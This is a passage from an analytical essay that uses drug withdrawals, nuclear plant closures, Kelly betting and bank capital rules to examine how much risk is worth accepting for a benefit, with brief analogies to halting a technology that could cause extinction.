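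In a longer-term model covering 20 years, natalizumab provides 0.38 more QALYs than interferon beta-1a, an older treatment, after subtracting 0.06 for PML. The risk of PML over about 18 months of treatment would have to rise from 1 to 7.6 per 1,000 patients before interferon became the better choice. Compared with no treatment, the gain is 0.80 QALYs, which raises the halting threshold to about 14 per 1,000. The acceptable risk roughly doubles when patients have no alternative, because they have about twice as much to gain.

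A European exercise using a different method reached thresholds twice as high. IMI PROTECT's *Weighted Net Clinical Benefit (w-NCB)* gives a case of PML a weight of 55.9, a worsening of disability 5.6 and a relapse 3.9. If only these three outcomes matter, the weights imply that natalizumab is better than interferon up to a PML risk of about 15 per 1,000 and better than a placebo up to about 30 per 1,000. The difference between the methods mattered little in practice, because the estimated risk was far below both sets of thresholds.

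The suspension was still reasonable. In early 2005 nobody knew whether the three cases were the only ones, and a risk ten times higher would have made interferon the better choice. At the rate Dorsey and colleagues estimated, the average patient lost about eight days of healthy life over roughly 16 months without the drug. The losses were uneven, though, and NEJM Clinician notes that some patients have had severe relapses after interrupting treatment.

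The pause provided a better estimate of the average risk, but doctors learned which patients were most at risk only through wider use. In *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues (2012) found about 11 cases per 1,000 among patients who had antibodies to the virus that causes PML, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and had used natalizumab for 25 to 48 months. They estimated 0.09 cases per 1,000 or fewer among patients without the antibodies.

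By July 2019 more than 200,000 people had taken natalizumab, and about 4 in 1,000 had developed PML, a rate of 1.1 cases per 1,000 patients per year of treatment. The long-term model's threshold for switching to interferon was about 5 cases per 1,000 patients per year. The highest-risk group in 2012 was slightly above that threshold, at about 5.5. Once doctors could identify these patients, they no longer had to make the same decision for everyone.

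### RotaShield: a vaccine that did not

The RotaShield vaccine was much less dangerous than natalizumab, but it never returned to the market. The FDA licensed it in August 1998 to protect infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. In July 1999 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to stop using it after 15 reports of intussusception, a bowel obstruction that can kill if untreated. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Early estimates put the risk of intussusception as high as 1 in 2,500 vaccinated infants, and later ones put it at about 1 in 10,000.

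The trials before RotaShield's approval gave weak evidence of the risk. Five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, compared with one of about 4,600 who received a placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. A test designed to stop useless drugs from looking effective does little to reveal rare harms. The trials of the next rotavirus vaccines enrolled more than 60,000 infants each, largely to check for intussusception.

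At the time, rotavirus killed a few dozen American children a year and roughly half a million children worldwide, nearly all of them in poor countries. The table compares the deaths the vaccine might have prevented and caused. The figures are rounded, and the assumed reduction in rotavirus deaths is 80 percent in the United States and 50 percent in a poor country.

| Per million vaccinated infants | United States | Poor country |
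|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without the vaccine | 10 | 3,300 |
| Deaths prevented | 8 | 1,650 |
| Bowel obstructions caused | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths from those obstructions | 1, if 1% are fatal | 100, if all are fatal |

In a poor country, the vaccine would have saved more than 16 lives for every death it caused, even if every obstruction had been fatal. It would have done more harm than good only if the risk of obstruction had exceeded about 1 in 600.

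In the United States the vaccine also prevents more deaths than it causes, but the net gain is only a few lives per million infants. With the early risk estimate of 1 in 2,500, it would have caused four deaths for every eight it prevented. Someone who gave double weight to deaths caused by a vaccine would have seen no net benefit. Withdrawal was therefore defensible for American children, who could usually get good hospital care for diarrhoea.

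The American decision also affected children elsewhere, because health officials in poorer countries were reluctant to use a vaccine that the United States had judged too dangerous for its own infants, and the manufacturer stopped making it. Other rotavirus vaccines were on the market by 2006, but the World Health Organization did not recommend vaccination in every country until 2009. If RotaShield had reached one in ten of the children at risk and prevented half of the deaths among them, it would have saved about 25,000 lives a year. It might not have reached that many, since later rotavirus vaccines took years to become common in poor countries.

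Most of the benefit lost by stopping RotaShield would have gone to people outside the United States. A regulator whose duty is only to its own citizens has no reason to count that benefit, so a threshold that is right for one country can be far too strict for the world.

### Why medicine is an imperfect guide to ruin

A death from a drug is irreversible for the patient, but other patients and their doctors survive to learn from it. If 100,000 people each run a separate 1 in 1,000 risk of dying from a drug, about 100 will die, and regulators can count the deaths and revise their estimate. A single 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 100,000 has the same expected number of deaths, but regulators would probably see no cases before everyone died. Natalizumab was stopped after just three cases of PML, and RotaShield after 15 reports of intussusception. There would be no such early count for extinction,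 although smaller accidents might give some warning.

Regulators can also recall a medicine. Natalizumab and RotaShield were both off the market within 14 months of approval, which protected people who had not yet taken them from their side effects. Learning by doing is therefore far safer with a drug than with a technology that people could not withdraw.

Patients can also usually refuse treatment, unlike people facing the launch of superintelligence, which Bostrom compares to surgery. The people who took natalizumab after 2006 had discussed its risks with a doctor, and each stood to gain personally. Infants could not consent to RotaShield, but their parents could decline it. Doctors also know from earlier patients roughly how dangerous a treatment is. Montazerhodjat and Lo could base their figure for the harm of a bad drug on records of people hurt by earlier treatments. The corresponding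 figure for a catastrophe that has never happened would have to come from theory or expert judgement.

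## Energy: what closing nuclear plants cost

Withdrawing a drug leaves some patients without treatment, but when a government closes a power station, other stations have to supply the electricity people still use, and those may be dangerous too. The nuclear closures after the Fukushima accident show how much this can matter.

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within days and soon decided to close the others by 2022. Japan had stopped all its reactors by May 2012. Both shutdowns are natural experiments, meaning events that change one thing for reasons unrelated to the results researchers want to measure. German reactors cost no more to run after the tsunami than before, so economists can attribute much of what happened next to the closures.

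### Germany burned more coal

According to TSE's *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, output from coal and gas plants fell overall after 2011, but by less than it would have if the reactors had stayed open. The cost of the closures depends on that difference, which nobody can observe directly. Simply comparing German coal use before and after 2011 would be misleading, because wind and solar power were growing quickly at the same time.

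Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated these costs from the hourly output of individual power plants. Their 2020 working paper of the same title describes training a machine-learning model on about 4.5 million of these hourly records from 2015 to 2017. The model predicts how much electricity each plant will generate in a given hour, based on the weather, fuel prices, which other plants are available, and how much demand is left after wind and solar power. It treats each connection to a neighbouring country as another plant, so imports can also help meet demand.

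They then ran the model twice for 2010 to 2017, once with the closures and once assuming that the closed reactors had kept running at 80 percent of capacity. In the second run, the other plants had less demand to meet. The difference between the runs is the estimated effect of the closures.

The model explained 93 percent of the variation in plants' yearly output on data held back from training. But its results have no standard errors, and those for 2011 to 2014 assume that plants responded to demand and prices then as they did later.

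The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours (TWh) of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh of this, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, with brown coal supplying most of the rest. The working paper put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year. Deaths from air pollution accounted for $8.7 billion, based on 1,100 deaths a year valued at $7.9 million each. Climate damage added $1.8 billion and higher operating costs $1.6 billion. The total subtracts a benefit of $0.2 billion from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents.

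The published article lowers the total to between 3 and 8 billion euros a year, still mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Currency explains little of the drop, since $12.2 billion was worth about 10.8 billion euros in 2017. The rest must come from changes in data, methods or assumptions, and the working paper's own checks show how sensitive the total is to them:

- Using pollution measured near the plants, instead of the emissions that plants reported, cuts the cost of the deaths to $4.3 billion, or about 540 deaths a year. The total would then be about 6.9 billion euros. This method probably counts too few deaths, because it includes only people living within 20 kilometres of a fossil-fuel plant.
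- Valuing each life at $3 million instead of $7.9 million brings the total to $6.4 billion, or about 5.7 billion euros, without changing the number of deaths.

Either change alone would bring the total within the published range. The closures may also have encouraged Germany to build more wind and solar power. When Jarvis and colleagues allowed for an extra 30 TWh a year of renewable electricity by the end of the period, the cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion.

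The campaign group WePlanet (2026) estimates a much higher toll of 24,000 deaths from the whole phase-out. It assumes that coal replaced 98 percent of the lost electricity until 2023. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that coal replaced only about two-thirds, so WePlanet's figure is probably too high.

### Japan used less electricity

Japan replaced its nuclear power mostly with imported fossil fuels, which made electricity more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, studied whether people died because they heated their homes less. They used monthly records from Japan's 21 largest cities between 2007 and 2014.

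Neidell and colleagues tested whether cold weather became deadlier where electricity prices rose more, after allowing for seasonal patterns, national trends and other changes in each city. Nuclear power had supplied 44 percent of Hokkaido's electricity and none of Okinawa's. By the end of 2014, prices had risen by 38 percent in the Tokyo region but by only about 15 percent in the regions that had used little nuclear power. The government approved price rises on the basis of suppliers' costs, so higher demand didn't cause them.

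A 10 percent price rise reduced household electricity use by about 3 percent two months later. An hour below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by 0.028 percent compared with a mild hour, and a 10 percent price rise increased that effect by about a third. Higher prices had no clear effect on deaths in hot weather. In total, they caused about 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. If the rest of Japan responded the same way, the national total would be over 4,500.

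Neidell and colleagues compare the deaths from higher prices with those from the accident. Radiation may eventually kill about 130 people, and another 1,232 had died as a result of the evacuation by March 2015. That total of about 1,362 is slightly more than the 1,280 deaths attributed to higher prices in the 21 cities, so higher prices killed more people than the accident only if the national estimate is right. The national estimate assumes that the rest of Japan has similar weather to those cities. Winters vary a lot, from about 2,000 hours below freezing a year in Hokkaido's largest city to 43 in the Tokyo region.

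*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, an earlier version of the study, concluded that stopping nuclear production had caused "more harm than good". The revised version rightly leaves this out. The deaths from higher prices need to be compared with the deaths that the closures might prevent in future accidents, not with deaths from the 2011 accident, which closing reactors in 2012 could not prevent.

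In *Energy Saving May Kill*, He and Tanaka (2023) attribute only 10 to 30 percent of the fall in electricity use to higher prices. To avoid blackouts, the government set regional targets for cutting electricity use by up to 15 percent and urged people to set their air conditioners no lower than 28°C. He and Tanaka compared regions with different targets and linked the campaigns to about 7,710 deaths a year, with the largest effect in extreme heat. Adding these to the deaths from higher prices could count some people twice, because both the campaigns and higher prices reduced electricity use.

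He and Tanaka's finding strengthens the evidence that the shutdown caused deaths, but many of those deaths resulted from its speed. Japan lost about 30 percent of its electricity supply in 14 months. A slower shutdown, or advice that older people should keep using their air conditioners, might have prevented many of the deaths.

Neither Japanese estimate includes deaths from the extra pollution. Kharecha and Sato (2019) calculate that Japan and Germany could have prevented about 28,000 deaths between 2011 and 2017 by cutting coal instead of nuclear power. This comparison is the more useful one for a government that can choose which plants to close first.

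### How likely would an accident have to be?

Closing reactors is worthwhile only if the expected accident harm it prevents exceeds the cost of closing them. If closure costs C a year and an accident would cost A, closure must lower the yearly probability of an accident by more than C/A. This is the basic rule for p* when the loss is much larger than the gain.

If a severe accident in Germany would cost 400 billion euros, and closing the nuclear plants costs 3 billion euros a year, closure is worthwhile if it reduces the yearly probability of an accident by more than 0.75 percentage points. If closure costs 8 billion euros a year, the reduction must be more than 2 points.

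Published estimates of accident frequency are far lower. Jarvis and colleagues cite a statistical analysis in which Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette estimated a 50 percent chance of another accident on Fukushima's scale somewhere in the world within 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses benchmarks of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. The table converts these figures to a group of ten reactors, the number Germany closed between 2011 and 2017.

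| Basis | Yearly probability for ten reactors |
|---|---|
| Needed for closure to pay, if an accident costs 400 billion euros | 0.75–2% |
| World record: Chernobyl and Fukushima in about 20,000 reactor-years | 0.1% |
| NRC benchmark for core damage | 0.1% |
| Wheatley and colleagues' estimate, scaled to Germany | 0.01–0.03% |
| NRC benchmark for a large early release | 0.01% |

Even if nuclear accidents happened as often as they have worldwide, closing the plants would be worth the cost only if an accident cost 3 to 8 trillion euros. The upper figure is almost twice Germany's yearly economic output. Jarvis and colleagues calculated that closure would be worth it only if the chance of an accident over 21 years was at least 33 percent. They used their earlier estimate that closure cost $12 billion a year and assumed an accident would cost $750 billion.

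They also consider whether policymakers might just be cautious about rare disasters, and conclude that such caution would require extreme risk aversion. Buchak's risk weighting, with r(q) = q², would roughly halve the required probabilities to about 0.4 and 1 percent, still well above the estimates.

The numbers for Japan are closer. Replacement fuel cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014, while one estimate puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at 35 to 80 trillion yen over 40 years. To justify the fuel costs alone, the shutdown would have had to lower the yearly probability of such an accident by 4 to 9 percentage points. Japan had one such accident in the 45 years after its first commercial reactor opened, which suggests a yearly probability of about 2 percent. This estimate is crude because it rests on a single event, but it shows that a short halt to inspect the reactors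 and strengthen their defences was much easier to justify than a long one.

### What the calculation leaves out

Supporters of closure can reply that nobody knows the cost of the worst accident. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that Fukushima would cost 21.5 trillion yen, while another estimate put the cost at 35 to 80 trillion. The accident could also have been much worse. Most of the radioactive material blew out to sea, and in March 2011 the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission outlined a worst case in which people as far away as Tokyo might have had to leave. An accident that emptied a large city could plausibly cost trillions of euros.

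A long period without accidents is weak evidence about the risk of rare, severe ones. By 2011, Germany's reactors had run for roughly 800 reactor-years without a severe accident. At the 95 percent confidence level, that record alone is consistent with a risk as high as almost 4 percent a year for ten reactors, which would be more than enough to justify closing them. The worldwide record lowers that limit to about 0.3 percent, provided that German reactors were no more dangerous than average. But it includes only two severe accidents, which are too few to establish how often one ten times as costly would occur.

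Waste is also hard to price, because some of it stays dangerous for many thousands of years and the cost depends heavily on the discount rate. Jarvis and colleagues report estimates of 1 to 4 euros per megawatt-hour for waste and accidents together. At $30 per megawatt-hour, roughly ten times the usual figure, the benefit of closure would still be only $2 billion a year. These figures exclude the danger that civilian nuclear programmes help more countries build weapons. Closing reactors in Germany probably did little to reduce that danger, though the danger could be a serious reason to keep the technology out of some other countries.

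These are good reasons to doubt any precise figure for the benefit of closure, but they don't make Germany's decision to close reactors before coal plants look wise. The number of deaths from coal was also uncertain, but those deaths were happening every year. To defend the decision, someone would have to argue that accidents far worse than Fukushima were reasonably likely in Germany.

Most Germans supported the phase-out anyway, with 81 percent in favour in a 2015 survey. This fits the engineer Chauncey Starr's finding that people tolerate much less risk when they have not chosen it, although most people who breathe coal smoke have not chosen that risk either.

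### Closing a plant for good

A reactor that stops for a year can usually start again, but dismantling it can make the closure permanent. Germany's last three reactors shut in April 2023, and all of its closed reactors are now at some stage of decommissioning, the process of permanently retiring a plant. ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026) reports that no commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after decommissioning began.

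Some engineers think Germany could be an exception. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) describes a letter in which former plant managers asked the German government to stop the dismantling. The report they relied on, by a consultancy and a pro-nuclear group, concluded that up to 14 reactors could run again and that restarting them would remain possible for several years. However, the managers accept that the plants' owners have no interest in restarting them under current rules.

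Delaying demolition, like delaying deployment, therefore has option value. Germany could have closed its reactors but kept them in working order, at some cost, until it had enough clean electricity to replace them. This would have been valuable in 2022, when Russia cut gas supplies and energy prices soared. Jarvis and colleagues' estimates use data from before that crisis, so they probably understate what Germany gave up.

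### Why governments changed their minds

Several governments moved back towards nuclear power in 2025 and 2026:

- **Belgium** repealed its 2003 phase-out law in May 2025, citing secure supplies, energy prices and the climate. It still closed three of its oldest reactors that year.
- **Japan** dropped its aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible in February 2025. In January 2026 the owner of Fukushima Daiichi restarted a reactor at another site, its first since the accident. The government wants to import less fuel and expects data centres and chip factories to need more electricity.
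- **Spain** may abandon its plan to close reactors that supplied about a fifth of its electricity. Conservative parties that favour nuclear power won the election in November 2026, according to Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026), though energy was not the main issue.
- **The United States** is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart three closed plants. They had shut largely because their electricity was too expensive. Two now have contracts with technology companies that will pay extra for carbon-free power for data centres.

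Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. About three-quarters of voters in a referendum that August supported restarting it if regulators found it safe, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

These governments mostly cited benefits, namely more electricity from sources that didn't depend on imported gas or add to climate change. Larger benefits raise the halting threshold, so they are a sensible reason to reconsider a closure, but they don't make a reactor safer. ABC News quotes Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists as saying that public money for the American restarts should go towards safety, because engineers designed many plants for the natural disasters of an earlier climate.

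### Safety goals that leave out the alternative

Under the safety goals the NRC adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' risk of death from other accidents, and nuclear power should add no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of death from cancer. The cancer limit is about 2 deaths per million people a year. If all the pollution deaths that Jarvis and colleagues estimated in their working paper occurred in Germany, the coal burned to replace the reactors killed between 7 and 13 people per million a year across the whole country, several times the cancer risk the NRC allows for people living near a nuclear plant.

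The 1986 policy also says nuclear power should be no more dangerous than competing ways of generating electricity, but gives no numerical limit for this comparison. In 1987 a court ruled that the NRC could not consider costs when deciding how much safety was adequate, but could when deciding whether to require more.

Congress and the president have since told the NRC to pay more attention to benefits. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power or its benefits to society. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security alongside health and safety.

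Counting a nuclear plant's benefits can save lives if coal would replace it. But national security, one of those benefits, has no agreed measure, and a regulator that weighs it separately for each plant could use it to justify almost any risk. Deaths from the replacement fuel are a better place to start, because regulators can compare them directly with deaths from reactor accidents.

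## Finance: growth, crises and the risk of ruin

An investor can choose how much to stake, and a financial regulator can choose how heavily banks may borrow, whereas a government has to either keep a reactor open or close it. Taking more risk in finance can bring faster growth, but also a greater chance that the investor goes broke or the banks set off a crisis.

### How much to stake

Suppose someone can bet repeatedly on a game they win 60 percent of the time, and each win pays as much as they staked. Staking everything every time maximizes their average wealth, because each bet then adds 20 percent on average. After 20 bets, the average is 38 times the starting amount. But one loss leaves them with nothing, and the chance of winning all 20 bets is about 1 in 27,000.

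Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, looked instead for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Let p now be the chance of winning, b the profit per unit staked and f the share of wealth staked. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + bf, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The long-run growth rate is therefore

p log(1 + bf) + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is highest when

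f = p − (1 − p)/b.

In the example, f is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20 percent. The table shows what a starting amount of 1 becomes after 100 bets. Typical wealth is the median, the middle result if many people played.

| Share staked each time | Average wealth | Typical wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 51 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2,200 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 83 million | 0 |

Staking more than 20 percent raises the average result, because a few people become enormously rich, but lowers the typical one. At 40 percent, a typical bettor loses money even though the odds are favourable. Someone who mistakenly thought the chance of winning was 70 percent would stake that much.

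A larger payoff justifies a larger stake. With a 60 percent chance of winning, the Kelly stake rises from 20 percent of wealth when b is 1 to 40 percent when b is 2 and 56 percent when b is 10. As b grows without limit, the stake approaches the chance of winning, 60 percent, so staking everything makes sense only if losing is impossible.

The bet is worth making at all if the chance of losing is below b/(b + 1), which is the rule for p* with a gain of b and a loss of 1. Kelly's rule therefore accepts the same bets as the basic rule when the stake can be small, but it rejects any all-or-nothing bet with a chance of ruin, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Jones's log curve can justify almost any risk of extinction only because he gives death a finite value.

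### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued against Kelly's rule for decades, mainly on the grounds that it maximises expected utility only for people with log utility. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends the rule for many uses but accepts this point.

Kelly argued that a gambler who follows the rule and reinvests winnings will, in an endless game, eventually overtake anyone who always stakes a different share, and then stay ahead. He did not base the rule on how people value money. A gambler who may bet only one dollar a week, and may not reinvest, should instead maximise average winnings. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), Samuelson granted that a Kelly bettor would almost certainly beat "me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". But a person can reasonably turn down a strategy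 that almost always wins if they care enough about the cases where it does badly.

Investors who follow Kelly's rule can still lose almost everything. Ziemba describes a simulation in which 1,000 investors each started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, with an average profit of 14 percent of the stake per bet. Under Kelly's rule, the median investor ended with about $17,000 and 166 ended with more than $100,000, but one ended with $18. When investors staked half as much, the worst result was $145, but only one investor passed $100,000.

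Samuelson's objection matters most when the payoff is very large. The table compares the best stakes under log utility and under greater risk aversion (γ = 2), again with a 60 percent chance of winning.

| Profit per unit staked (b) | Best stake, log utility | Best stake, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 52% | 22% |
| 10 | 56% | 21% |
| 100 | 60% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 4% |

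With γ = 2, the best stake first rises and then falls as the payoff grows. If b is 100, staking 10 percent is enough to make a winner 11 times richer. Because utility has a ceiling, more wealth than that would add little, so it is better to keep the other 90 percent safe. In Jones's model of how long to run a dangerous AI, the total risk worth taking also rose and then fell as growth got faster.

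Kelly's two conditions for applying his theory outside gambling were that people can reinvest their profits and can vary how much they put at risk. A technology whose harm grows with its use could meet both, for example if a government let it into only part of the economy. A technology that could kill everyone even at small scale fails the second, because limiting its use would not limit how many lives are at risk.

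### Choosing how much capital banks need

Banks fund most of their lending with borrowed money, including deposits. The rest is capital, which belongs to the shareholders and absorbs losses first. A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 5 becomes insolvent if its assets lose more than 5 percent of their value. Regulators usually set minimum capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones.

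More bank capital makes crises less likely, but it can make loans more expensive, because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, used a three-part calculation to compare these effects in *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010).

The first is the cost of a crisis. If output eventually returns to its old path, the median estimate is 19 percent of one year's GDP. If output stays 3 percent lower forever, the cost at a 5 percent discount rate is about 63 percent of a year's GDP, which is also the median across all comparable studies. A permanent loss of 7.5 percent brings the cost to 158 percent.

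The second is the probability of a crisis. Using six models, the Basel Committee estimated that banks with capital of 7 percent, roughly the historical average, face a 4.6 percent chance of a crisis each year, or about one every 22 years. At 8 percent capital the chance falls to 3 percent a year, and each further increase in capital lowers it by less.

The third part is the cost of capital. Each extra percentage point of capital raises loan interest rates by about 0.13 points, which discourages investment and lowers output by about 0.09 percent a year. The table combines all three parts. The last three columns give the net gain compared with 7 percent capital, as a percentage of yearly output.

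| Capital ratio | Yearly chance of a crisis | No permanent loss | 3% permanent loss | 7.5% permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% | 3.0% | 0.20 | 0.87 | 2.32 |
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.33 | 1.71 | 4.70 |
| 13% | 0.5% | 0.21 | 1.96 | 5.73 |
| 15% | 0.3% | 0.08 | 1.92 | 5.90 |

If crises do no permanent damage, the best ratio is 10 percent, which means accepting a crisis about every 70 years. With a permanent loss of 3 percent, the best ratio is 13 percent, and a crisis occurs about every 200 years. With a permanent loss of 7.5 percent, the net gain is still rising at 15 percent, the highest ratio in the study. The Basel Committee gave this case less weight because a long slump after a crisis may have other causes, such as slower productivity growth.

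By contrast, a larger benefit from cheap lending justifies a lower capital ratio. If each point of capital reduced output by 0.18 percent instead of 0.09, the best ratio with a 3 percent permanent loss would fall from 13 to 11 percent, and the acceptable chance of a crisis would double from 0.5 to 1 percent a year.

### Why other estimates are higher

The Basel Committee assumed that banks pass every extra cost on to borrowers, and that investors do not accept lower returns when banks become safer. Miles, Marcheggiano and Yang (2011), in *Optimal Bank Capital*, tested the second assumption on British banks. They found that when a bank borrows less, its shares become less risky and shareholders accept a lower return. In their main case, this cancels about 45 percent of the rise in funding costs, and doubling a bank's capital lowers national output by only about 0.15 percent.

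They also point out that banks can deduct interest payments, but not dividends, from their taxable profits, so a bank that borrows less pays more tax. This is a cost to the bank but not to society, because the government receives the money.

To estimate the chance of a crisis, Miles and colleagues used almost 4,500 yearly changes in income per person from 31 countries, some starting in 1821. They assumed that risk-weighted assets lose value in proportion to a fall in GDP, and that a crisis happens when this loss wipes out banks' capital. In their model, a crisis lowers output by 10 percent at first, and a quarter of that loss is permanent. The best capital ratio is then 19 percent, or 17 percent if output recovers fully.

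The best capital ratio can depend heavily on whether the model includes rare disasters, defined as a 0.7 percent chance each year that income falls by 35 percent. If capital is cheap, the best ratio is 47 percent with these disasters and 20 percent without them. In the main case it is 19 percent either way, because protecting banks against such a large fall would cost more than it was worth.

*Optimal capital ratios for banks in the euro area* (Soederhuizen, Kramer and colleagues, 2021) puts the best ratio between 15 and 30 percent, depending on the country. The studies define capital and risk differently, so their percentages aren't exactly comparable, but they give little support to the low levels of capital that banks held before 2008. History also suggests that banks can hold more capital without a large economic cost. From 1880 to 1960, British banks had on average about half as many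 assets per pound of capital as in recent decades, and economic growth was not obviously slower.

### Do countries with crises grow faster?

In *Systemic Crises and Growth* (2008), however, the economists Romain Rancière, Aaron Tornell and Frank Westermann found that among 58 countries from 1960 to 2000, those with occasional financial crises grew faster on average than those with stable finances. Thailand, for example, had a severe crisis in 1997, yet its income per person grew more between 1980 and 2002 than that of India, which avoided such a crash.

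The study measured crises by the skewness of credit growth. Skewness is negative when lending usually grows steadily but occasionally collapses, and close to zero when unusually good and bad years balance out. Countries with more negative skewness tended to have faster GDP growth. This doesn't suggest that more crises are always better, because skewness captures rare crashes, not frequent ones. If credit collapsed every second year, skewness would be about zero.

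This pattern is also not evidence that the crises themselves cause growth. Rancière and colleagues explain it with a model in which firms struggle to borrow because lenders can't easily enforce contracts. Lenders who expect a government rescue if many borrowers fail together are willing to lend more, which raises both investment and the risk of a crisis. As the model predicts, the pattern was strongest in countries with open financial systems and moderate problems enforcing contracts. But causation could also run the other way, since countries with good prospects attract more lending.

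These findings only partly conflict with the studies of bank capital. Extra lending brings a large benefit where good businesses cannot get loans, and may justify a higher risk of crisis there, but the benefit is smaller in rich countries, where most sound firms can already borrow. The data also end before the crisis of 2007–09, which hit many rich countries hard, and include no country that failed to survive its crises.

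### Regulators loosen the rules

In December 2025, the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for bank capital from 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets, after weighing the effects of both lending and crises on GDP (*Financial Stability in Focus*, 2025). It estimates that a crisis costs just under half a year's GDP, and that today's requirements are worth about £15 billion a year compared with the capital that banks held before the financial crisis.

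The Bank of England wants lower capital requirements for banks to encourage lending. Half of the reduction reflects better measurement of risk, and the other half comes from counting a buffer as part of the basic requirement instead of adding it on top. The case for the cut doesn't depend on a higher estimate of what lending is worth. The Bank also found that raising capital may have become cheaper for banks, which is a reason to require more of it. The new benchmark is near the bottom of the range the Bank considers best for growth, and none of the 14 outside estimates it reviewed favoured less capital.

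It is also unclear how much extra lending will follow. British banks already hold capital worth about 2 percent of risk-weighted assets above what the rules require, and the largest paid out around £90 billion to shareholders over three years. If they pay out the capital that the change frees up, the public will bear more risk without getting more loans.

In November 2025, American regulators approved a reduction in an extra capital requirement for the largest banks, which applies equally to all assets, however safe. They wanted to stop the requirement from discouraging banks from holding and trading US government bonds. When they proposed the change that June, Federal Reserve staff estimated that it would lower required capital by about $213 billion, or 27 percent, at the banks' main subsidiaries, but by only 1.4 percent at their parent companies. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor,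 voted against it because he thought it would make the failure of a large bank more likely and more costly. He and his colleagues disagreed about how much safety to give up for a smoother bond market, a narrower benefit than the general growth that the Bank of England considered.

### Bailouts

Governments often rescue banks because letting them fail could stop payments and lending across the economy. A rescue can limit the damage from a crisis, but expecting one encourages banks to take risks. Suppose a bank with capital of 5 can make an investment that has a 90 percent chance of gaining 4 and a 10 percent chance of losing 40. The investment loses 0.4 on average. Shareholders, whose losses stop at 5, gain 3.1 on average, while the bank's lenders lose 3.5.

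Lenders who feared that loss would demand higher interest, and the investment would no longer appeal to shareholders. If lenders expect a bailout, they have no reason to charge more, and taxpayers bear the expected loss of 3.5. Requiring more capital makes shareholders bear more of the loss. With capital of 20, their expected gain falls to 1.6, and with capital of 40 they would reject the investment.

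Since 2008, many governments have tried to replace bailouts with resolution, in which officials keep a failing bank's essential services running while shareholders and some lenders absorb the losses. In 2015 the Bank of England judged that credible plans for this reduced the capital banks needed by about 5 percentage points. That is a large reduction to base on plans that have had so little testing in a major crisis. The Bank of England cites its successful resolution of Silicon Valley Bank UK in 2023, but that bank was small. When the much larger Credit Suisse failed the same month, Swiss authorities arranged a publicly supported takeover by UBS instead of using the resolution plan.

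### Why a banking crisis is not ruin

People can rebuild after even a severe banking crisis. In the Basel Committee's middle case, output ends up 3 percent below its old path but grows as fast as before. The Committee acknowledges that past crises would have looked more dangerous without rescues. Extinction would leave no taxpayers to fund a rescue and no later growth to make up for the loss.

Banking crises are also common enough to study. The Basel Committee drew on two lists of crises among its members since 1985, one with 24 and the other with 34. Even so, the capital ratio it estimates to be best ranges from 10 percent to more than 15 percent, depending on how long the damage from a crisis lasts.

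Applying this kind of calculation to ruin would require more precision than any data could provide. In the Basel Committee's middle case, a safeguard that costs 0.09 percent of output is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by at least 0.14 percentage points, or about 1 in 700. If ruin cost the equivalent of 100 years of output, the same safeguard would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of ruin by as little as 1 in 110,000. Economists can try to detect the first effect by comparing countries and decades, but they could not observe the second.

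## How much risk people and experts have accepted for a benefit

Another way to find a halting threshold is to infer it from the risks people already live with. The American engineer Chauncey Starr tried this in a 1969 article in the journal *Science*, "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk". He hoped to learn from accident records how many deaths a society will tolerate for a given benefit, so that governments could use the answer to judge new technologies.

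Starr measured risk as the chance of death per hour of exposure. For activities that people choose, such as hunting and skiing, he measured the benefit by how much a typical participant spent on them each year. For those that people can't easily avoid, such as electric power, he estimated how much they added to a person's yearly income. He also compared accident rates in mining with miners' hourly wages.

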